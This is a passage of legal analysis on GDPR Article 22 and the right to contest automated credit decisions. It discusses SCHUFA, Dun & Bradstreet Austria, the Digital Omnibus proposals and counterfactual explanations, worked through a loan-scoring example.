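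The test in WP251 depends on what the reviewer can do and actually does, while the test in SCHUFA depends on how far the outcome follows the score. A careful officer could satisfy WP251 and still agree with the software in 98% of cases, perhaps because the software is usually right. High agreement is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself show whether the score is good or the reviewer is lazy.

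When a lender gives its officers real discretion, the applicant loses her right to contest under Article 22(3), even though an officer may repeat the software's mistake. This rule is based on the assumption that a human in the process protects her well enough, which researchers have tested in experiments on human reviewers.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke?

Article 22(1) gives people a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, which can be read as either a prohibition or a right that a person must invoke. Under the first reading, a lender may not automate its refusals unless one of the exceptions applies, even if nobody complains. Under the second, it may automate them until an applicant objects.

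The wording favours reading the article as a right that a person must invoke rather than as a prohibition. The article uses the word "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject, in a section whose heading begins "Right to object". Luca Tosoni, who defended this reading in 2021, could also point to the directive on data protection in policing, which the EU adopted on the same day as the GDPR. Its parallel provision requires member states to ensure that such decisions are "prohibited" unless a law authorises them, so the legislators could evidently have written an explicit prohibition into the GDPR too. Bygrave had read the 1995 directive similarly, as requiring a right that each person could choose to exercise.

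The structure of the article favours reading it as a prohibition, and this argument seems stronger. If automated decisions were lawful until somebody objected, explicit consent would be an odd exception, since anyone happy with automation could stay silent. The safeguards would also be weakest for the least justified decisions, because they attach only to the exceptions. A lender with no contract, statute or consent to rely on could automate its refusals and owe the applicant no human review until she objected. People also cannot object to automation they do not know about. WP251 also interprets the article as a prohibition.

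The Court of Justice settled the question in SCHUFA, holding that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" that can be breached even if the person does not invoke it. The Court gave little reasoning beyond a reference to its Advocate General, who had advised it on the case. It built on the point later in the judgment, where it described scoring of this kind as prohibited unless an exception applies.

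A loan applicant does not need to have objected before the refusal. A data protection authority can also act against the lender on its own initiative, which helps applicants who never find out that their refusal was automated.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the wording of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposal. It would remove the phrase "right not to be subject to" and instead provide that a controller could base a significant decision solely on automated processing "only where" it could rely on a contract, a statute or explicit consent. The proposal would also specify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it.

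The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty, which is a reasonable concern. The current article states a right and then lists exceptions, and a court established that this amounts to a prohibition only five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. A plain list of permitted cases would be easier to follow. The meaning of "necessary" is also uncertain. Humans can take almost any credit decision, slowly and at a cost, so a strict reading might make the contract exception almost useless and push lenders towards consent forms that few people read.

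Replacing the right with a list of permitted cases would have kept the substance of the Court's prohibition, although people would have lost an explicit right they could cite. The addition about contracts, however, would have changed the substance. Under WP251, a lender has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and human review is the obvious candidate. The Commission's explanatory recital would have limited the comparison to automated methods, with the controller expected to use the least intrusive of those that were equally effective. Most lenders could then have relied on the contract exception without considering human review.

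The right to contest would probably have survived this, because the Commission's proposal left Article 22(3) unchanged, and that paragraph grants the right for decisions under the contract exception. More people would have faced lawful automated refusals, but they could have contested them. Although the amendment was meant to create certainty, it merged paragraphs 1 and 2 into a new paragraph 1 without updating paragraph 3, whose safeguards would still have applied to "points (a) and (c) of paragraph 2", which would no longer have existed. A court would presumably have read this as a drafting error.

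European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, opposed the change. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making and describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they objected to a narrower definition of personal data. The definition matters for automated decisions because Article 22 does not help people whose data fall outside the GDPR.

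The member states' governments at first seemed to drop the changes to Article 22 in a Council compromise text of February 2026, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. But the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate dated 22 June, amends the article again. It appears to restore the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision, but its recital also appears to keep the Commission's statement that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could take it. If that wording survives, people would keep the right in its familiar form, and lenders would still get the more generous reading of "necessary".

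This is somewhat at odds with the Council presidency's position in a note written eleven days earlier, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). There the presidency argued that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core principles and concepts, and its list of simplification measures did not include Article 22. The presidency may have regarded the new wording as only a clarification, but it would be more than that for a lender deciding whether it needs human reviewers.

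The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed its final position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's summary of the agreed changes to the GDPR does not mention Article 22. This is weak evidence either way, since a news summary could easily leave out a small change to the contract exception. The June draft remains the best available indication of what the governments want.

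The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposed GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates them on privacy. The civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. It largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

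Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can't begin until it does. In March 2026, the heads of state and government had called for agreement on the whole package before the end of the year. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies in its 2016 wording, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA.

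## What must happen when someone contests a decision under the GDPR?

Where Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. The GDPR also sets a deadline for replying to such a request but leaves most of the procedure to the controller.

If the lender's software refused the loan applicant without any human involvement, and the lender validly relies on the contract exception, the applicant has all three rights.

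### The three safeguards

*Human intervention* means that a person reconsiders her case. Article 22(3) refers to intervention "on the part of the controller", so the lender can use its own employee. As with meaningful involvement, WP251 expects the reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the decision, and here it adds that the reviewer must assess anything the applicant sends. The European Data Protection Supervisor repeated this in a 2021 opinion on automated credit assessments, but *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions* (Svetlichnaya, 2025) points out that the opinion did not define "authority" or "capability". It is therefore unclear whether a loan officer who may correct typing errors but may not depart from the cut-off of 400 has enough authority.

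*Expressing her point of view* lets the applicant add information the software did not have, for example by writing that she paid on time and attaching a bank statement. Bayamlioğlu notes that people may want to do this even if they are not challenging the decision, for example to tell the controller about circumstances its system fails to consider. The right is of little use if nobody has to read what she sends. Convention 108+ requires controllers to take people's views into consideration. Article 22(3) does not include this wording, and the duty comes from WP251.

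*Contesting the decision* is the hardest of the three safeguards to define. On the narrowest reading, it means asking for human intervention because one disagrees with the result. The applicant would get a second look at her file, and the third safeguard would add almost nothing to the first two.

### Is contesting more than asking for a second look?

Sarra argues that the right to contest is a separate right and the strongest of the three. The legislators listed it separately, so it should have its own meaning. It also applies only where automation is lawful, so it can't just be a right to complain that a computer made the decision. By the time the refusal arrives, the lender should already have told the applicant about the automation, and she may already have had her data corrected, which leaves the decision itself to dispute.

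Sarra takes the meaning of "contest" from Roman law, where *litis contestatio* was the moment when the parties fixed, before witnesses, what the judge had to decide. On this view, a person who contests a decision sets out a dispute that somebody must then judge. The controller has to provide a kind of internal forum, faster and less formal than a court, where the person can be heard and present evidence. The decision must also be "equidistant", meaning that whoever makes it favours neither side.

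Sarra also shows that the narrow reading leads to odd results. If an officer looks at the applicant's file and confirms the refusal, the lender could argue that, because a human took part, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22(3) no longer applies. The applicant would then lose her right to contest by using her right to human intervention. A lender could exploit this by telling an officer to confirm every refusal.

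The opposite problem arises if she contests the refusal but does not ask for a human. The lender might have a second program decide the dispute, if that decision also falls under one of the exceptions. She could contest that decision too, and a third program could decide her new challenge. Only a request for human intervention would stop this series of automated decisions, but it would again end her right to contest.

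Sarra's solution is to treat the safeguards as steps, so that someone who has used one can still use the next. If the officer merely confirms the refusal, the machine's decision still stands and the person refused can still contest it. If the officer changes it, the result is a new decision made by a human. Sarra also doubts that a program should ever settle such a dispute, because judging an argument about one person's situation takes more than statistics about other people.

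Bayamlioğlu reaches a similar position by a different argument, treating contestation as the purpose of Article 22(3) and human intervention as the minimum means of achieving it. The controller must at least consider the merits of the objection and justify its decision. Bayamlioğlu compares this to an *obligation of result* in contract law, under which a reasonable effort is not enough. The controller must decide on the objection, though not necessarily in the person's favour. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, treated the safeguards as rights that people can enforce separately. They thought human intervention need not lead to a further challenge if that would be costly and unlikely to succeed.

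Sarra's argument is weakest where it demands an equidistant reviewer, because Article 22(3) leaves the review with the controller, and a lender's employee is not neutral between the lender and an applicant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a more realistic version for private firms, in which an internal appeals unit is separate from the original decision-makers and has its own standards, and people can appeal further to an outside body. The paper describes contestation as "a credible second look", so a second look can also be demanding.

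The third safeguard most plausibly adds a duty to decide the objection itself. Without that duty, an officer could open the applicant's file, see one missed payment, recalculate the score as 390 and confirm the refusal. A competent person would have reconsidered the case, but if the officer never dealt with her bank statement, nobody would have decided whether she missed the payment, which is what she disputes.

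A 2020 Council of Europe recommendation, quoted by Svetlichnaya, gives some support to Sarra's view that contestation includes the other two safeguards. Under the recommendation, which does not bind the EU, contestation should include an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. In the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, legislators replaced the right to "contest" in the Commission's proposal with a right to "request a review", but it is unclear whether they thought the two differed. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice listed the three safeguards without explaining how they differ.

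### What the applicant can dispute

Bayamlioğlu compares an automated decision to a legal one, in which somebody applies norms to facts and attaches consequences to the result. A person can dispute each part. Bayamlioğlu's 2018 essay, *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, sets out this scheme, and the 2022 article develops it.

A model's input is a set of *features* describing a person, such as income or the number of missed payments. The applicant can dispute the value recorded for a feature or the choice to use that feature. The 2018 essay gives the hypothetical example of a health insurer that takes an online search for deep fryers as a sign that a customer eats fried food. The customer could reply that the search shows nothing about their diet.

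A separate **decision rule** turns the model's output into a consequence. The applicant may accept that her score is 390 and still ask why the lender refuses people who score below 400.

The same score might also determine her interest rate or credit limit, or the lender might pass it on to other firms. An error that would be tolerable in one context may be serious in another.

Someone contesting a credit decision needs to know who was responsible for each part of it, so that she can send each objection to somebody who can act on it. One firm may have reported a missed payment and another may have built the scoring formula, while the lender chose the cut-off.

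Once the applicant knows where the decision may have gone wrong, she still needs a legal ground for reversing it. Article 22(3) contains none, so Bayamlioğlu looks for grounds in the law of the field concerned, such as consumer, employment or insurance law. If the lender deducted points for ethnic origin, discrimination law would give her a ground. If she thinks that 30 points is too much for one late payment, she may have a good argument but no rule that obliges the lender to agree. She could also challenge the legal basis for the automation by arguing that it was not necessary for the contract, or that the lender used her data for an undeclared purpose.

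Aler Tubella and colleagues want policies to state openly which rules apply to each use of automated decisions. This would help the reviewer as much as the applicant, because a reviewer with no list of rules to check can do little more than repeat the calculation.

### From the request to the reply

The applicant must first know that she can contest the refusal. Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to tell her that it automates such decisions and to inform her of certain rights, including access, correction and objection, but the right to contest is not among them. WP251 recommends that controllers include a link to an appeals process in the message that announces the decision, with a timescale and a named contact, but this is only good practice. The GDPR also sets no time limit for contesting, so it is unclear whether the lender must reopen a refusal from two years ago.

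Once she has sent her request, Article 12(3) requires the lender to tell her what it has done about it without undue delay, and within one month at the latest. The lender can add two months if the request is complex or it has received many requests, but it must tell her so and explain why within the first month. The maximum of three months may be too long for somebody who needs the loan to buy a particular house. The lender normally can't charge her.

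When a loan applicant disputes a lender's record of a missed payment, Article 22(3) does not settle whether she must prove that she paid or the lender must prove that she didn't. The accountability principle in Article 5(2) helps her because it requires the lender, as controller, to demonstrate compliance, including the accuracy of personal data. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, December 2023), a case about a data breach at Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice relied on this principle to hold that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate. By the same logic, the lender should have to show that its record of the missed payment is right. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) goes further, arguing that the operator of an AI system should have to demonstrate that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms.

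It is harder to put the whole burden on the lender when the applicant brings new evidence, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the applicant, rather than the lender, must then explain why the contract makes her likely enough to repay, because the lender's model has no input for it. A sensible division would have the lender prove that its records are accurate and the applicant prove the facts she adds, but the GDPR does not specify this.

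**How closely must the officer review the refusal?** The officer might decide the application afresh or only check the refusal for mistakes. If the record of a missed payment is false, both methods lead to a score of 420 and a loan. If the applicant missed the payment only because her bank's systems were down, an officer checking for mistakes will find none, but one who decides afresh might conclude that the missed payment isn't evidence that she is unreliable.

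Besides false inputs and new evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues recognise *predictive multiplicity* as a ground for reversing a decision. It occurs when equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender had trained its model on past loans instead of writing a formula, and could have trained ten models that fitted the data equally well. Four would approve the applicant and six would refuse her. Six models are wrong if she deserves the loan and four are wrong if she doesn't, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

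This is a good reason for someone to consider her case individually, since the refusal may have depended on an arbitrary choice of model. It is a weaker reason to give her the loan, because it does not show which models are right. The GDPR does not expressly require the lender to train the other nine models, although Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a broad reading of the right to an explanation would cover this kind of uncertainty.

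**Does she get reasons if the officer confirms the refusal?** Article 22(3) does not mention reasons. Under Article 12(4), a lender that does not act on her request must tell her why within a month, and that she can complain to an authority or go to court, but a lender that has reviewed the file can say that it did act. Her separate right under Article 15 to information about the automated decision does not clearly cover the officer's reasoning. Sarra's and Bayamlioğlu's interpretations would both require reasons. Without them, a right to contest is hard to take seriously, because she could not tell whether the officer had even opened her bank statement.

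Contesting a decision does not suspend it, so the loan refusal stands in the meantime. Restricting the use of the disputed payment record under Article 18 doesn't get the applicant the money either. Suspension would be of little use to her, since she never had the loan. It would matter far more to a driver whose account a ride-hailing platform has closed, because the driver loses income every week until somebody decides the challenge.

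### Rules, standards and substantive rights

These gaps come partly from the type of right the legislators chose. Kaminski and Urban classify contestation systems in two ways. The first is whether the law sets the details in advance. A contestation *rule* specifies details such as deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a contestation *standard* states that people may contest and leaves the details to later decision-makers, who may be private firms. The second is whether the law covers more than procedure. A *procedural* system regulates only how people contest, while a *substantive* one also gives them grounds on which they can win.

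They illustrate the four combinations with existing laws:

| | Mainly procedural | Also substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | US notice-and-takedown system for online copyright | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| **Standard** | Right to contest in Article 22(3) GDPR | EU "right to be forgotten" |

When a platform removes someone's video after a copyright complaint, US copyright law lets that person send a counter-notice. The platform then restores the video after ten to fourteen working days unless the person who complained goes to court. The law sets out these steps precisely but does not require the platform to judge who is right about the copyright.

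The Fair Credit Billing Act lets credit card holders dispute errors on their bills, and it settles several points that Article 22(3) leaves open. It defines a billing error and gives the customer 60 days to write to the card company, which must acknowledge the letter within 30 days. Within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, the company must correct the bill or investigate and explain in writing why it believes the bill is right. It may not try to collect the disputed amount until it has done so.

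The right to be forgotten gives people a substantive claim to have a search engine remove certain results about them. The search engine has to weigh that claim against the public's interest in the information, but it can design most of the procedure itself.

A standard is useful because it can cover a loan, a job application and a closed account, which need different procedures. The disadvantage under Article 22(3) is that the company whose decision is in dispute fills in the details. More precise procedures would not solve everything. Stewart analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that challengers needed access to the evidence and a substantive law that made somebody liable. A deadline for the lender's reply would not help an applicant who had no such law to rely on.

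### National laws that add detail

Member states can fill some of the gaps, especially for decisions authorised by statute. In a 2019 comparison of national laws, Gianclaudio Malgieri described Ireland's approach as procedural because it specifies steps that controllers must take. He described the French and Hungarian approaches as more proactive because they add new safeguards. Malgieri also put the United Kingdom in the procedural group, but it has since left the EU and replaced its version of Article 22 in 2025.

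*France* has one of the most useful provisions in Article 47 of its data protection act. A public body may automate some individual decisions, but it may not decide an administrative appeal by automated processing alone. This prevents Sarra's chain of programs reviewing other programs, at least in the public sector. The public body must also keep enough control over its system to explain to a person, in detail, how the system processed their case. For automated decisions based on a contract or consent, the controller must, on request, give the person the rules behind the processing and its main characteristics, except for legally protected secrets.

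Section 57 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 covers automated decisions that a statute authorises or requires. Unless the decision grants what the person asked for, they must be able to make representations, request human intervention and request an appeal. The section lists the appeal separately from human intervention, which supports the view that the two are different, but it does not say what the appeal must involve.

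Germany deals with the problem of people not knowing their rights, but only for some health insurance claims. Section 37 of its data protection act allows health insurers to automate certain decisions on claims under binding fee schedules for medical treatment. An insurer that will not pay a claim in full must offer the three safeguards and tell the customer about them by the time it announces the decision.

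Of these three laws, only the French one would help an applicant refused by a private lender, and it would give her information rather than a better review.

### Other rights if the lender does not change its decision

The applicant has other rights under the GDPR that do not depend on Article 22, so she can use them even if the lender persuades a court that an officer made the decision.

Correction under Article 16 may be the simplest route. The lender must correct the false missed payment without undue delay, and Article 19 requires it to tell anyone who received the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 16 does not oblige the lender to reconsider the refusal, but she can apply again, and the same formula will now give her 420. This works only because the error is in the data. If she disputed the cut-off or the weight of a late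 payment instead, there would be no inaccurate data to correct.

Sarra explains that an objection under Article 21 is directed at the processing of the data, rather than at the decision. It is available if the controller relies on a public task or on its own legitimate interests, so the applicant can't use it against scoring that the lender bases on her contract. She might be able to use it against a credit agency. She would have to give reasons relating to her situation, and the agency would have to stop unless it could show compelling grounds for continuing or needed the data for legal claims. She could also have the processing restricted while the agency's grounds were being checked. The GDPR thus settles who bears the burden of proof and what happens in the meantime for objections, but not for contested decisions.

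Under Article 77, a loan applicant can complain to a data protection authority free of charge. The authority can order the lender to comply with her request, for example by giving her a proper review, but it has no general power to grant the loan. A complaint may also take a long time; the one in the SCHUFA case took 20 months. She can go to court if the authority does not tell her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months.

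Article 79 lets her sue the lender without first complaining to an authority. She can sue where the lender has an establishment or, since it is a private company, where she lives. The court can decide whether the lender breached Article 22(3), and may have to settle what "contest" means to do so. However, the GDPR does not give anyone a right to a loan, so a claim for the loan itself would need a basis in national law.

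She can also claim damages under Article 82, for financial loss or for harm such as distress. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, May 2023), the Court of Justice held that a claimant must show a breach of the GDPR, actual damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage need not reach a threshold of seriousness. If the applicant had to take a more expensive loan elsewhere, the extra interest would be her loss, and she could use the lender's formula to show that she would have scored 420 without the false entry. Her claim would be much harder to prove if the payment really had been late and the officer had ignored her account of the bank's outage, because she would have to show that a proper review would have led to a different decision.

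## What must a person be told in order to contest a decision?

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR set out what a controller must tell people about automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this information must be enough for people to contest the decision. A lender can meet that standard without publishing its model, but an applicant may still need evidence that an explanation would not include.

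### What Articles 13 to 15 require

A lender that takes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 must tell the applicant so without being asked. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and envisaged consequences for her. When the lender collects data from the applicant herself, for example through a form, Article 13 requires it to provide this information at that time. When it gets the data from somebody else, such as a credit agency, Article 14 applies and the lender normally has a month at most.

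Article 15 gives her the same information on request, at any time. It also entitles her to a copy of her data and, if the data did not come from her, to any available information about their source. With that information, she could find out which creditor reported the missed payment and ask that creditor to confirm that she paid.

The duty to describe the logic applies "at least" to decisions covered by Article 22. If a loan officer genuinely decides, the applicant can still get a copy of her file, but she can't count on an explanation of the score. Lawmakers are discussing changes to the right of access as part of the Digital Omnibus, according to Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), published by a German law firm.

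### The refused phone contract

The leading case on these articles is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

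The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, because CK could not understand from it how the agency had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to do so. The city considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

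CK challenged the city's refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed four items as a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

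The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, so that she could check its answer. She had good reason to check, because according to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

### What counts as meaningful information

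The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice how much of this is required under Article 15(1)(h). The Court of Justice began with the wording, which differs between languages. Some versions of the GDPR require useful or relevant information, others require important information, and the English "meaningful" can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It interpreted "logic" as the procedure and principles a controller applies to personal data to reach a result.

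The Court relied more on the argument from purpose. It held that, for a solely automated decision, the main purpose of this information is to let people effectively exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision. Those rights would not fully protect someone who could not understand the reasons for the decision before contesting it. Drawing also on Recital 71, the Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. This settled the academic dispute of 2016 to 2018 in favour of a right to explanation. The Court reasoned from the right to contest, as Sarra and Bayamlioğlu had proposed.

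The controller must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. It can't just send her a complex mathematical formula or a description of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. "Equal weighting" was short and easy to read, but it was too vague for CK to tell how her data had led to the refusal, and it did not match the actual assessment. If the Viennese court confirmed that discrepancy, the agency would have to explain it. A controller also can't avoid giving an explanation by claiming that its system is too complicated to explain.

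In the loan example, "We consider your income and payment history" would fail this test. An adequate reply could still be short:

> We used your yearly income of €30,000 and one missed payment. Everyone starts with 300 points. Each €1,000 of income adds 4 points, and each missed payment takes off 30. You scored 390, and our software refuses everyone below 400. With no missed payment, you would have scored 420.

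This reply contains the whole formula, but the Court's objection does not apply because the formula is simple and comes with an explanation. A lender whose model has thousands of weights would have to identify the factors that mattered and describe their effect on the applicant.

CK also wanted to be able to check whether the agency was telling her the truth. The Court answered that she can check her data, since the opening words of Article 15(1) give her access to them, including a credit profile that the agency itself has produced. But it did not require the agency to give her the means of testing the explanation, such as the expert's list of other scores. Someone who suspects that an explanation is untrue will probably need help from a data protection authority, which can demand the underlying information from the controller.

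### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Under Recital 63, access to data should not harm trade secrets, but controllers should not refuse all information for this reason. The Court of Justice put this into practice by requiring controllers to submit any information they believe contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, to the competent authority or court. That body then weighs the interests involved and decides whether the person may see all or part of the information.

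The weighing must be done case by case, so the Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a business or trade secret.

A controller can thus no longer decide for itself which information to keep secret, as SCHUFA did when it withheld its factors and weights from OQ as trade secrets. It is less clear when the controller has to hand the information over. If it can wait until somebody complains, an applicant who is refused the information on grounds of secrecy must first start a procedure, which can take years. In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after an Austrian court had found in her favour, and the Viennese court still had to apply the ruling.

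### How to calculate a counterfactual explanation

The Court held that the Viennese court could find CK's credit profile sufficiently explained if she was told how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles the *counterfactual explanation*, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

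As Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define it, a counterfactual explanation has two parts. A person received the score *p* because certain variables had the values *v₁*, *v₂* and so on. If the values had instead been *v₁′*, *v₂′* and so on, with everything else unchanged, the score would have been *p′*. Wachter and her colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires the controller to reveal the inner workings of its model, since a counterfactual only describes how the result depends on facts about the person.

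To find a counterfactual, a computer looks for the smallest change to the person's data that produces the result she wants:

min over *x′*, max over *λ*:  *λ* · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is her actual data, *x′* the altered data, *f* the model and *y′* the score she wants. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. The second term, *d*, is the distance between the altered data and the actual data. The computer finds the best *x′*, then raises *λ* and searches again, until the score is close enough to *y′*.

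The loan applicant has an income of 30 and one missed payment, so *f*(*x*) = 390, and she wants *y′* = 400. Suppose first that only her income may change, and that *d* is the change in income divided by 10. With *λ* = 0.01, the best answer is an income of about 32.19, which scores 398.75. With *λ* = 1, it is about 32.50, which scores 399.99. As *λ* grows, the answer approaches 32.5, which scores 300 + 130 − 30 = 400.

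The other counterfactual keeps her income the same and removes the missed payment, which gives a score of 300 + 120 = 420. This is above the target, but a lender that approves everyone who scores 400 or more can count any passing score as a success.

Which of these is the smaller change depends on how the lender measures distance. As a first choice, the 2017 paper suggests dividing the change in each variable by that variable's typical spread and adding up the results:

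*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

MAD is the *median absolute deviation*. For income, it is the median of the distances between each customer's income and the median income. If the MAD is 10 for income and 1 for missed payments, the extra income counts as a change of 2.5 / 10 = 0.25 and removing the missed payment counts as a change of 1 / 1 = 1, so the software reports the income. If the MAD for income were 2, the extra income would count as 1.25 and the software would report the missed payment. If more than half of the customers had never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments would be zero. The formula would then divide by zero, and somebody at the lender would have to choose a scale by hand.

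A technical choice that the applicant knows nothing about may therefore determine whether she learns of the false entry. Giving her several different counterfactuals, as the paper recommends, reduces the risk that she will not learn of it.

The choice of distance measure also affects what a person is told. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and then calculated what each student would have needed for an average prediction. With raw distances, one student would have had to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. When they scaled each variable by its spread, the student needed a more believable average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 instead of 18.3.

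### What a counterfactual reveals and what it hides

A loan applicant who is told "With no missed payment you would have scored 420" learns which fact to dispute and that correcting it would get her the loan. The statement "With an income of €32,500 you would have scored 400" is equally true but gives her nothing to dispute. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, this second statement is probably also not a sufficient explanation on its own, because she could not tell from it that the lender had used her payment history.

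Even the more useful statement leaves out whether the decision was justified. A counterfactual describes how different facts would change a model's output, but the model may be relying on facts that are irrelevant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives the example of someone who considers a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. They would trust that person less under a different star sign, even though star signs have no bearing on trustworthiness. Likewise, the applicant cannot tell from the figure of 420 whether people who miss one payment are worse at repaying loans, or whether the lender may lawfully deduct 30 points for a missed payment.

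She also cannot tell whether the lender treats everyone alike. Her two counterfactuals would be the same even if the lender deducted only 10 points from customers who have a savings account with it.

Counterfactuals sometimes expose discrimination. In the experiment with law students, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, so a white student who saw only their own might have wrongly concluded that the model ignored race. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept that large-scale statistics are probably a better tool for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

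### Evidence beyond explanations

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations are not enough to justify reversing a decision, even if the person adds her own sound intuitions. They examine counterfactuals, LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one for people similar to the applicant, and Anchors, which finds conditions that almost always determine the decision for such people.

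| Method | Intuition that the explanation may contradict | What the contradiction proves, if the intuition is right |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | A wrong decision about somebody similar |
| LIME | A higher income should not count against an applicant | An inaccurate prediction for somebody similar |
| Anchors | Certain facts are reason enough to approve a loan | A wrong decision about somebody similar |

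"Somebody similar" may or may not be the applicant. Suppose she learns that a person with an income of 32.5 and one missed payment would get the loan she was refused. If two people so alike ought to be treated the same, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the other person. Her intuition that they should be treated the same could also be wrong, because small differences sometimes matter. For example, a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old with the same finances.

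For this reason, Freiesleben and colleagues want challengers to have evidence that can show a decision is wrong by the lender's own standards, namely false data, disagreement between equally good models, and facts that the model left out. To obtain and use this evidence, the applicant would need the data that the lender used about her, the chance to submit more, a figure for how often equally good models disagree about her, and *what-if access*, which would let her try a limited number of alternative inputs in the lender's model. For example, she could enter zero missed payments and see the score change to 420.

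They think the GDPR arguably grants all four, but their case is stronger for some than for others. The Court of Justice confirmed her right to access her data in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Her right to express her point of view lets her send further evidence, which the lender should assess under the WP251 guidelines.

It is less certain that applicants have a right to test how different data would change the result. The Court accepted that information about the effect of changed data can be a good explanation, but a lender could provide this in a letter, and the judgment does not require it to let applicants query the model themselves.

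The case for disclosing disagreement between models is the weakest. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on a broad idea of explanation and on Recital 71, which calls on controllers to minimise the risk of errors. But the Court defined the explanation as covering the procedure and principles *actually applied*, and a lender that trained one model did not apply the nine others it could have trained.

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that all this would cost lenders money and might expose proprietary information. They reply that if a lender cannot support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them. This is reasonable as policy, and it fits Article 22(3), which requires lenders that automate decisions to have safeguards. But the argument does not establish that those safeguards include these particular kinds of evidence.

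Part of the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues ask for consists of explanations, so their argument is a much weaker objection to explanations in general than to a lender that chooses one explanation and provides nothing more. To win a challenge based on a false entry, the applicant must show that the correct entry would have changed the decision, and "with no missed payment you would have scored 420" is a counterfactual explanation. What-if access lets the applicant get more explanations of this kind, in answer to questions the applicant chooses.

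Explanations also help people decide where to look. A credit file may contain hundreds of entries, and a copy is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which ones lowered her score. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves accept that signs of an error nearby can be a starting point for a challenge. If Huang and Grote are right that a challenger only needs enough information to trigger a review, a starting point may be enough at this stage.

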